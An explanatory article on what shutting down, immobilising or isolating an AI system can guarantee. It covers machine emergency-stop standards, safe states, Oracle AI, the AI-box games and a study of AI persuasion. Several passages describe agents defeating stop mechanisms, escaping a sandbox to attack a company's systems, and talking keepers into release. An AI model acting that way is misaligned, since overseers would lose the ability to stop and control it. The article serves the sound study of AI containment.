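# Is a switched-off AI system safe? What shutdown, immobilisation and isolation can and cannot guarantee

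## What it means to disable an AI system

Disabling an AI system means taking away some or all of its ability to act. People can immobilise a robot, isolate a program by closing its connections, or shut a program down by ending its run. Shutdown is the most familiar form, and a system counts as shut down whether or not the files it started from survive.

Common sense suggests that switching off an AI system makes it safe. In 2016, while he was US president, Barack Obama joked to Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab that "You just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it out of the wall at the right moment (a copy of the conversation is on the Future of Humanity Institute's website). Physical restraint is a cruder remedy. In early 2026, employees at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, had to restrain a dancing humanoid robot that swept plates and chopsticks off a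 table after someone accidentally set it to a more vigorous routine (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). Holding a dancing robot's limbs removes most of the danger because it does damage mainly with its limbs, but other AI systems can do damage by other means.

The idea of controlling a machine by switching it off is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing (1951) argued that people might one day reasonably describe a digital computer as a brain. Near the end, while discussing people's irrational reasons for disliking that idea, he said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel humbled as a species. He did not claim that turning off the power would work, and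 the same talk contains a reason for doubting it. People who give a machine its orders, he said, need not know what those orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. People who don't know what their orders will lead to will have trouble choosing when to turn off the power.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot always intervene in a machine they have made, mostly because it may act too fast. A car may hit a wall before its driver can notice the danger and react. Similarly, if a machine works through its incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the machine's owners to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. The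 argument applies even if the switch works and the machine does not resist. Wiener concluded that when an action is too fast and too final to interrupt, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want.

### The parts of a system

Turing's listeners could picture a single machine, such as the Manchester Computer he mentions in the talk. Cutting its power stopped all of it. A present-day system may have parts that are hundreds of kilometres apart and belong to different companies, so unplugging one does not stop the others. For example, a wheeled robot with one arm might carry crates in a warehouse while a language model in a remote data centre decides what it should do next.

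The model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers fixed by training. On a disk, the weights are files and do nothing. To run the model, computers in the data centre load the weights into memory and use them to turn an input into an output. Here the input is a description of the warehouse with camera pictures, and the output is a short text, perhaps an instruction to take crate 14 to loading bay 3.

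That text moves nothing by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gathers the pictures, passes them to the model, reads the text that comes back and converts it into commands for the robot. It then repeats the process with the result, which is how a model that only produces text can complete a task of many steps. A model together with its harness is an agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies provide for the halting of machines, emphasises the distinction between model and harness. A model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more", and the email goes out only if a program with access to an email account sends it. Perez refers to "the program", but adds that in a working system several programs share the job. One drives the model, others connect it to tools, and others provide the services that the tools use.

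What a harness can do depends on its accounts and on the credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that open them. The warehouse harness needs a key to command the robot. It might also have accounts for the stock database, for ordering supplies and for messaging staff, and be able to run the conveyor belts and open the dock doors. The robot's arm would then be one of several ways it can act on the world, and possibly a minor one.

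The last part of the system is the robot's body, which many agents lack. A small onboard computer drives the motors and avoids collisions, because a signal to a distant data centre and back may take too long for these tasks. The robot can therefore keep moving for a while without any instruction from the model.

### Six ways of disabling it

Perez complains that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a machine look like a single act that turns it from on to off. The warehouse example supports his complaint, because the operators there have at least six options, each of which takes away a different set of powers.

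Operators can immobilise the robot's body by pressing an emergency stop (a control that overrides the machine's other functions), locking the wheels or pinning the arm. This does not stop the model, which runs in a data centre. It still receives pictures from the motionless robot and produces text, and the harness can still order supplies, write to the staff and run the conveyor belts.

When a model in a data centre controls a warehouse robot, operators can cut the network between them, but the effect depends on where they cut it. If they switch off the wireless link in the warehouse, the robot stops receiving instructions, but the model keeps every connection that does not pass through the building. If they disconnect the computers in the data centre, the model can communicate only with someone at a console in the room. In both cases the robot falls back on its own small computer, and it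 may stop when the signal fails or finish its last task, depending on how the manufacturer designed it.

Revoking the accounts leaves every cable in place and instead cancels the system's digital keys. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and all its authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. For example, the operators might withdraw the ordering account but leave the harness able to read the stock list. Revocation is only complete if every service honours it. Some keys still work until they expire, and an account that nobody remembered to list stays open.

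Suspending the program halts the model and the harness but leaves the computer's memory unchanged. Everything the system needs to continue is still there, including half-finished plans, and one command resumes the program from the same point.

Cutting the power to the data-centre machines erases their working memory. The weights, the harness and any notes the harness saved remain on disk, so the operators can restart the system, but anything unsaved is lost. The robot has its own power supply, usually a battery, which someone has to disconnect separately.

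Deleting the weights is the only one of the six measures meant to make it impossible to bring the system back. On its own, it may not stop a system that is already running, because a computer that has loaded the weights can keep running from memory after the files are deleted. The operators also have to end the run, and the deletion is final only if no backup or other copy exists.

The table covers each measure separately, on the assumption that the operators carry it out completely. Depending on the measure, they cut the network connection at the data centre, cut both power supplies, or end the run before acting on the weights.

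| Measure | Move? | Speak to people? | Compute? | Act through other machines? | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilise the body | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model never stopped; releasing the body restores movement |
| Cut the network | Only under the robot's own computer | Only to someone at the console | Yes | No new commands; earlier ones may still run | Model never stopped; reconnecting restores the rest |
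| Revoke the accounts | Only under the robot's own computer | Only to someone who reads its output directly | Yes | No new commands once every service drops the keys; earlier ones may still run | Model never stopped; new keys restore the rest |
| Suspend the program | Only under the robot's own computer | No | No | No new commands; earlier ones may still run | Yes, from the same point |
| Cut the power | No, apart from coasting or falling | No | No | No new commands; earlier ones may still run | Yes, from the stored files |
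| Delete the weights | Only under the robot's own computer | No | No | No new commands; earlier ones may still run | Only from another copy |

None of the six measures cancels actions the harness has already started. An order it placed an hour ago still stands, and a job it scheduled on someone else's computer will run on time, even if every copy of the weights has been deleted.

Perez is fairly confident about measures aimed at the harness. He argues that because it is conventional software, revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it, "whatever the model produces". That seems right for the warehouse, provided the harness cannot change its own permissions or find another way out. Perez sets much the same condition when he says that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Engineers do not always manage to build such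 controls. Perez recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What has to be true for the remedy to work

The everyday idea that a switched-off AI system is safe amounts to a testable claim: once people have disabled a system, it does no further harm. This claim is true only if all of the following conditions hold.

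1. The stop does no harm of its own.
2. A system that is still running cannot act through people or through its remaining connections.
3. The system does not prevent the stop.
4. Nothing carries on elsewhere.
5. The system stays stopped.
6. Somebody stops it in time.

Disabling a system requires all six conditions to hold, so confidence that they all hold should be lower than confidence in each one. If each held in 95 cases out of 100, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 74 (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). The 95 is made up for illustration, and the conditions are probably not independent. A system that can prevent itself from being stopped is presumably also better at leaving something running elsewhere. If so, failures would tend to occur together. All six conditions would then hold somewhat more often than 74 times in 100, but when one failed, others would tend to fail too.

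The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Perez gives the example of a process plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release of material it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. People want a stop to put the machine in a safe state, one in which they can leave it without its causing harm. For a robot arm holding a heavy crate above someone's head, the safe state may well be with the power on.

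The second condition matters after immobilising the body, cutting the network or revoking the accounts, because the model keeps running. A warehouse model with no robot and no accounts can still display text on a screen, and a person who reads it may do what the robot no longer can. Keeping a running system's connections to a minimum, which researchers call isolation or boxing, reduces this risk, but a system whose output nobody can read is useless.

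The third condition separates AI systems from older machinery. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism. Whether an agent would have any reason to do so is a question for decision theory, which uses expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a short route gives the robot a 90% chance of a delivery worth 10 points and a 10% chance of a spill worth −50, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and an agent that maximises expected utility will prefer it to a longer route that is certain to yield 3. Shutdown is another possible outcome in these calculations, with its own value.

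The fourth and fifth conditions concern things the switch does not control, namely other copies of the model and restarts. The warehouse example assumes that only one copy is running, but a company that sells access to a model usually runs it on many computers at once. A system can also be restarted without anyone intending harm. Operators commonly install a small supervising program that restarts another program when it stops, and unless someone turns the supervising program off too, the system may be running again within seconds.

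Speed is only part of the difficulty with the sixth. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. Its owner could switch it off on any day, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

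## Stopping a physical machine

Engineers had to make machines safe to stop long before anyone connected a language model to one. Perez points out that stopping an escalator without good reason can injure its riders. Saws, presses and cranes have their own hazards. A robot that takes instructions from an AI model has the same kinds of motors, brakes and heavy parts as other machines, so stopping it raises the same physical problems.

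### What an emergency stop does

The usual reference for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (International Organization for Standardization, 2015). It defines an emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. The function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once someone has pressed the button, the machine must stay stopped, and start commands must have no effect, until a person deliberately resets it. The reset itself must not start the machine.

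Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a motor, but it is not always the safest. Designers therefore choose between three stop categories set out in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines each one. A category 0 stop immediately cuts the power to the actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce movement). A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine comes to rest under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

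Category 0 exists because it needs the fewest working parts. No computer has to plan the braking, so it is suitable when the computer may be at fault. A robot manual on ManualsLib reserves it for cases such as a fault in the safety-related part of the control system. But each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit a post or a person's head that it would otherwise have avoided.

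Category 1 keeps the arm on its path. It can also be quicker, because many motors can brake electrically, whereas an unpowered motor with a heavy load may coast. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* recommends category 1 for emergencies because they need quick stops. However, this category depends on a controller that may itself have gone wrong. Designers can limit that dependence with a timer. In the manual on ManualsLib, the power goes off after one second or once the robot stands still.

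Category 2 is for machines that need power to stay safe, or that stop and start often. For example, a robot holding a sheet of glass with suction cups may drop it if the vacuum pump stops. CSDN's *Stop Categories*, a reposted engineering article, recommends category 2 for such machines but warns that they are still live when someone approaches. It adds that the standards do not allow category 2 for an emergency stop. According to Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, the emergency button on the company's arms triggers a category 1 stop, while a safety function or an external protective device triggers a category 2 stop. The category 2 stop presumably lets the arm resume quickly once a person who has stepped too close steps back.

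### Why stopping takes time and space

Every machine takes time to stop after someone presses the stop button or breaks a light beam. The controls have to react, and then the brakes have to slow the moving parts. Techman Robot warns that a robot arm keeps moving during this time and can transfer energy to anything it hits.

Factories deal with the delay by keeping people far enough away. A light curtain, for instance, is a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one, and it has to stand at such a distance that the machine is safe before the person arrives. ISO 13855, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), calls this the separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

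S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres, and may never be less than 100 mm.
- K is the speed at which the person approaches, in millimetres per second: 1,600 for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm.
- T is the overall response time in seconds, from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is safe.
- D_DS is the distance that part of a body can get through or past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, for example a hand that reaches between two beams.
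- Z is a supplement for the particular application, covering such things as measurement uncertainty and brakes that weaken.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm that takes 0.5 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers K × T = 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm. If D_DS is 200 mm and Z is 50 mm (both figures are made up), the light curtain has to stand at least 800 + 200 + 50 = 1,050 mm from the danger.

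If the calculation with the arm speed of 2,000 mm/s gives more than 500 mm, the designer may use 1,600 mm/s instead, but the result may not fall below 500 mm. With a response time of 0.28 seconds and no allowances, the faster speed gives 560 mm and the slower one 448 mm, so the minimum is 500 mm.

Most of the engineering goes into T, which is the sum of the response time of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to come to rest and a tolerance. Engineers who measure T on a new machine use the highest of ten results. T can change as brakes wear, and a walking person covers another 160 mm in every extra tenth of a second. The technical manual of OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, advises employers to keep checking how well a robot stops and whether its safety distances are still adequate.

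A mobile robot brings the danger with it. In that case the 2024 edition adds a term, S_M, for the movement of the hazard while it stops. As Pilz gives it:

S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_c²

Here v₀ is the machine's speed when the stop begins, d its deceleration, t_m the time it spends braking, a any acceleration still possible before the controls react, and t_c the response time of the controls. For example, a warehouse robot might travel at 1,500 mm/s, with controls that react in 0.1 seconds and brakes that stop it in another 0.4 seconds at 3,750 mm/s². If it does not accelerate before the controls react, S_M is 750 − 300 = 450 mm. Adding the 800 mm that the walking person covers gives 1,250 mm before other allowances.

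Distance is rarely a practical safeguard against a machine that stops slowly. If a heavy saw blade spins for 20 seconds after its motor stops, a person could walk 32 metres in that time, and few workshops have room to put a light curtain that far away. Where people could reach the danger zone too early, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a guard that stays locked until the risk has ceased. Reducing the machine's speed also helps. OSHA advises that robots move no faster than 250 mm/s while someone programs them at close range. At that speed, an arm can travel at most 125 mm in half a second.

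ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or loads that fall under gravity. The calculation also starts when a sensor reacts. If a person has to notice the danger and press a button, the machine keeps moving until they do. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 metres if its operator takes two seconds. ISO 13850 therefore forbids designers to use an emergency stop in place of guards and sensors.

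### The energy that remains

A machine at rest with its power off can still store a lot of energy. The table gives made-up but realistic examples. For comparison, lifting a one-kilogram bag by ten centimetres takes about one joule (J).

| Store | Formula | Example | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised load | mgh | 20 kg crate, 2 m up | 392 J |
| Compressed spring | ½kx² | 20,000 N/m, compressed by 10 cm | 100 J |
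| Capacitor | ½CU² | 1,000 microfarads at 600 volts | 180 J |
| Compressed air | pB × (ln(p/p₀) − 1 + p₀/p) | 10-litre tank at 6 bar above atmospheric pressure | up to about 7,600 J |
| Battery | Stored charge × voltage | 1 kilowatt-hour | 3,600,000 J |

In the formulas, m is mass, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), h height, k the spring's stiffness, x its compression, C capacitance, U voltage, p the absolute pressure in the tank, B the tank's volume and p₀ atmospheric pressure.

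The usual protection for a raised load is a brake that needs electricity to stay open. A spring presses the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the machine has power. When the power fails, the magnet lets go and the spring stops the joint. The EU Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) does not prescribe this design, but it requires that loads on lifting machinery cannot creep dangerously or fall freely when the power supply fails. It also prohibits a stopped part from drifting from its position if the drift presents a risk. However, a technician who releases this kind of brake by hand to free a trapped colleague may bring the arm down on both of them.

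OSHA warns that a burst hydraulic line may drop a robot's arm on a worker, and that a burst air line can whip about. Capacitors in the motor drives store electric charge and may stay dangerous for minutes after someone unplugs the machine. Manufacturers fit resistors to drain them, and the text on EUR-Lex requires a way to dissipate the remaining energy without risk to people.

Some circuits should stay on. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a piece of steel while a machine grinds or turns it. If the emergency stop cut the chuck's power while the piece was still spinning, the piece could fly off. ISO 13850 mentions magnetic chucks and braking devices as equipment that may have to keep working during a stop. The Machinery Regulation lets designers leave certain circuits connected to hold parts, protect information or light the inside of a machine, provided they take special steps to protect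 the operator.

The regulation also requires mobile machinery to have an easily reached device for disconnecting the battery. A disconnected battery still holds energy in its cells, and a damaged lithium battery can catch fire even when every motor is off.

The other danger is that somebody turns the machine on again. Maintenance workers guard against this with a procedure called lockout. They switch off every energy supply at its isolator, padlock each isolator, release or block any energy left in the machine, and check that the machine is de-energised before they touch it. Each worker keeps the key to their own padlock. An emergency stop is no substitute for lockout, and ISO 13850 notes that designers cannot count it as a measure against unexpected start-up.

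OSHA describes two accidents of this type. In one, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the robot's arm struck the worker's hand. In the other, a service company worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The dirty sensor had been holding the robot still, and once clean it signalled that the way was clear. The robot resumed its program and hit the worker. A robot waiting for a signal looks the same to a person nearby as one with no power.

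These cases fit the older studies from Sweden and Japan that OSHA cites, which found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when people work within the machine's reach. In another example, from an OSHA presentation, a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. Mistakenly believing a robot is off is a known cause of injury, even with ordinary industrial robots that have no AI, but these sources don't show how often such injuries happen.

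### Robots that fall over

An industrial arm bolted to the floor stays where it is when its brakes close. A humanoid robot stands on two small feet and, like a person, keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints. If the power goes off, the adjustments stop and the robot can fall. Locking the joints is not much better, since a robot locked in mid-stride can also fall.

If a 70 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.75 m, it releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.75 ≈ 515 J, as much energy as a 10 kg toolbox falling more than 5 metres. If it topples like a stiff rod 1.5 metres long, its head hits the floor at about 6.6 metres per second, or 24 km/h. The fall takes a little over a second from a lean of five degrees. The robot could land on anyone within 1.5 metres, and it may be hard to predict which way it will fall.

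ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop not to create additional hazards, but cutting the power to a standing humanoid at once (category 0) creates one because the robot falls. The standard does not allow an emergency stop that leaves the robot powered and balancing (category 2). That leaves a category 1 stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down and then loses power. But it can only do this if its sensors, motors and balance software still work, and a fault in one of these may be why someone pressed the button. A designer can reduce the problem by keeping the balance controller separate from the AI model, so that a fault in the model leaves the controller intact, but the robot would still fall if a knee joint broke.

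How a machine is stopped also matters outside factories. The minders of the dancing robot in the Cupertino restaurant held on to it. If they had cut its power instead, it might have fallen unless they caught it.

General stability rules do not solve this problem for walking robots. The Machinery Regulation on EUR-Lex requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and requires the manufacturer to provide a means of anchorage if the machine's shape does not make it stable enough. A walking robot cannot do its job while anchored. It could hang from an overhead line during tests, as many do in laboratories, but a restaurant or warehouse is unlikely to install one.

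ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The standard requires an emergency stop that people can press and a separate protective stop that sensors can trigger. It also calls for manufacturers to state how long a robot takes to stop and how far it moves in that time. ISO wrote the standard mainly for robot arms, which do not have to balance. It has therefore been working on another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots on legs or wheels that need their controllers running to stay upright. Until ISO publishes it, makers of humanoid robots have to work out from the general rules what counts as a safe stop.

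### When the stopped machine is the hazard

A machine can also be dangerous because it has stopped working, or because of where it has stopped. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez objects that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. Whether a state is safe can depend as much on the machine's surroundings as on the machine.

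In some chemical reactors, the reaction gives off heat. One pump feeds in the ingredients, a stirrer mixes them, and another pump sends cooling water around the vessel. Cutting all the power stops the feed, which helps, but it also stops the stirring and cooling while the ingredients already in the vessel keep reacting. Suppose the vessel holds 1,000 kg of a liquid that takes 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree, and the reaction initially gives off 50 kilowatts. Without cooling, the temperature rises by 1.5 °C per minute, so the first ten degrees take nearly seven minutes. Reactions speed up as they get hotter, and if this one doubles its rate every ten degrees, each further ten-degree rise takes half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to about 13 minutes, so the temperature would rise without limit within that time unless the ingredients ran out or the vessel burst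 first.

The safe way to shut down such a plant is to stop the feed first, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has died away, release any pressure, and turn off the pumps last. ISO 13850 allows for this in principle, noting that an appropriate stop may need a predetermined shutdown sequence. Engineers also prepare plants for unplanned power cuts. When the power fails, one spring can close the feed valve and another can open the cooling-water valve, but the cooling works only if water still flows without a pump.

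A plant may still need electricity to stay safe after it has shut down. In August 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey cut off the power at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, where the company had already halted production. The plant stored organic peroxides, which break down and can catch fire if they get too warm. The refrigeration failed, and the peroxides warmed and burned over the following days.

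Where a driverless car stops also matters. If it detects a fault, it can stop in its lane, where other traffic may hit it, or pull over to the side of the road, which is usually safer. Pulling over was the wrong choice in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, the Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before its final stop. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, put the top speed at 7.7 mph and found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision.

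In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because, according to its recall notice, a car could pull over after a collision when it should have remained stationary. One car had dragged a woman this way, without detecting that she was under it. The rules for an emergency stop would have prevented this, because they require a machine to stay stopped until a person resets it. But no one had pressed a button, and the car's automatic response to a collision allowed it to drive on. Requiring every car to stay put after any contact would also have prevented the dragging, but it would leave cars standing in fast traffic after a scraped bumper, so the designers had a reason to let them move.

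Stopping in place also causes trouble when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked other traffic, even though they had their own batteries and could still drive, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a staff member that it is safe to go. The company said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

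Even a small excess of requests can produce such a backlog. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars send twelve, 120 cars are waiting after an hour. Stopping and asking for help was probably a sensible precaution for each car, but a row of stationary cars still obstructs an ambulance that needs the junction, whether or not their software is working well. Withdrawing an AI model that many people rely on can cause similar disruption without physically blocking anything.

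### What a certified stop covers

When a manufacturer certifies an emergency stop, the certificate covers only the predetermined section of machinery that a given button stops. ISO 13850 calls this section the span of control. In the warehouse, the span might include the robot's wheels and arm and perhaps the conveyor belt. It is unlikely to include the data centre or the supplier who has just received an order.

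Within its span, the stop is very reliable but not perfect. ISO 13849-1, which ISO 13850 draws on, grades safety controls by the probability that they fail dangerously in a given hour. At performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, that probability is below one in a million. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that adds up to less than 0.9%. A factory with several hundred such controls should therefore expect an occasional dangerous failure, which is one reason to test the buttons regularly.

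This calculation covers worn contacts, broken wires and failed components, and assumes that nothing is working to prevent the stop. That assumption is reasonable if the button cuts the motors' power by opening a circuit that no software can close again. It is much weaker if the button only sends a message to a program that the AI model can edit, as in an experiment with a robot dog. Inspectors who certify a robot would need to know which arrangement it has, and they cannot certify that a bystander will press the button.

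ISO 13850 also requires designers to build the emergency stop so that people can decide to use it without first considering the consequences. This may be the hardest requirement to meet with a general-purpose robot. A frightened person has no time to think about falling loads, so the designer must do so in advance. The maker of a metal press can do this because a press repeats the same action thousands of times a day, but the maker of a humanoid that takes spoken instructions does not know whether it will be standing alone, carrying a pan of hot oil or helping a patient out of bed when someone hits the button.

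## A system that can only communicate

After the operators of the warehouse robot have immobilised it, revoked its accounts and disconnected the data centre, the model can still answer questions from a person at a console, and that person can do things the model cannot.

### Oracles

Some researchers have considered building AI systems that can only communicate from the start. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". An oracle might propose a drug or a bridge design, and people could test the drug or check the design before using it, without giving the oracle control of a laboratory or a crane. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

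The main difficulty is that an answer is useful only if it affects what somebody does. Suppose a supplier's customers ask an oracle whether the supplier will go bankrupt. If the oracle predicts bankruptcy, the customers leave and the supplier fails, but if it predicts survival, they stay and the supplier survives. Either prediction would be accurate, so training an oracle for accuracy alone does not favour the one people would prefer.

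Designers could deal with this by locking some forecasts away until the outcome is known and scoring the oracle only on those. Because nobody reads these forecasts beforehand, the oracle cannot use them to improve its score by influencing people. But it would then learn to forecast what happens when nobody reads its forecast, which is less helpful when many people rely on its forecasts.

Another option is to restrict what the oracle can say. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a suggestion by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow only yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries one bit of information, so 20 answers can single out one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages. A 300-word reply carries over a thousand bits, if English text holds about one bit per letter. One bit leaves little room for persuasion. However, a wrong "yes" when asked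 whether a loading bay is clear can still get someone crushed, and a person who receives only a "yes" has no reasoning to check.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. Developers could also run it on inferior hardware or data, make it depend on rewards that people control, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. For oracles, he suggests building several slightly different ones and comparing their answers. The comparison would catch a mistake that only one oracle makes, but oracles trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Bostrom also argues that restricting a system to a minimal communication channel cannot fully guarantee safety, because a capable enough system might persuade its keepers to release it.

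### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, challenged people who were sure they could not be talked into releasing an AI. He played the AI and a volunteer played the keeper, and they typed to each other privately for at least two hours. A keeper who had not released the AI by the end would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

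He won both games. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Another player who repeated the experiment reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

Nobody outside the games knows what persuaded the keepers, because the players agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky did not want sceptics to read a transcript and decide that they would have held out. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. For example, a keeper in a game might give in because he thinks a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously, but a real keeper would not have that reason.

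Five games are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three wins are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes the keepers were a random sample of people, which they were not. The keeper who lost one of the higher-stakes games later said he had gone in intending to be indifferent to the stakes because he was interested in the methods.

The rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, also differ from how a sensible laboratory would work. One keeper has sole power to release the AI and may not consult friends, and the person playing the AI can make up the results of any test the keeper runs on it. But a real keeper might face a system more capable than any human player, for months instead of two hours. The games are some evidence that a person could be persuaded to release an AI, though Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly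 anecdotal evidence".

### Measured persuasion

There is now much better evidence on how well AI systems persuade people in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, registered their plans before collecting the data.

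In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then paired them at random with a human persuader or an AI model, without telling them which. They exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information.

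Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
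|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

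Coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

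In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating.

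### From changing an opinion to opening the box

These results do not show that an AI could talk a trained keeper into releasing it. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 13 people in 100 would do as the AI asks. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations about subjects on which changing one's mind has no consequences, and they could give away at most £1. They had nothing to guard, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A keeper would know what the system is and what it must not be allowed to do, and could have a rule to follow however good the argument sounds.

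The coaching result doesn't show whether training would help a keeper, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained people to persuade, not to resist persuasion. Their result on speed is more useful to a keeper, because operators who isolate a system control its only channel and can limit how much it writes and how fast. Those limits would remove the system's advantage over a good debater, but a keeper may still find a good debater hard to resist.

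The fading of the effect would help less than it seems to, because a keeper has to be persuaded only for the minute it takes to reconnect a cable, whereas a voter has to remain persuaded until election day. A keeper also has to refuse every time. Nobody has measured the chance that a conversation would lead to a release, but if it were, say, 0.1%, the chance of at least one release in 1,000 conversations would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Requiring two people to agree would reduce this to about 0.1% if they decided independently. Independence is doubtful if both read the same arguments, so the second person should perhaps see only the request and not the conversation.

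A system may not need to ask for its release. Suppose the isolated warehouse model writes a program to plan deliveries, and an operator copies it onto a connected computer without understanding it. The operator has not agreed to release anything, but the program can now do whatever that computer allows. Yudkowsky's rules exclude this, because the player wins only if the keeper knowingly decides to release the AI. In practice, people are probably much more likely to follow plausible but harmful advice than to release a system deliberately, particularly if they are as bad at spotting false claims as the participants in the persuasion experiments.

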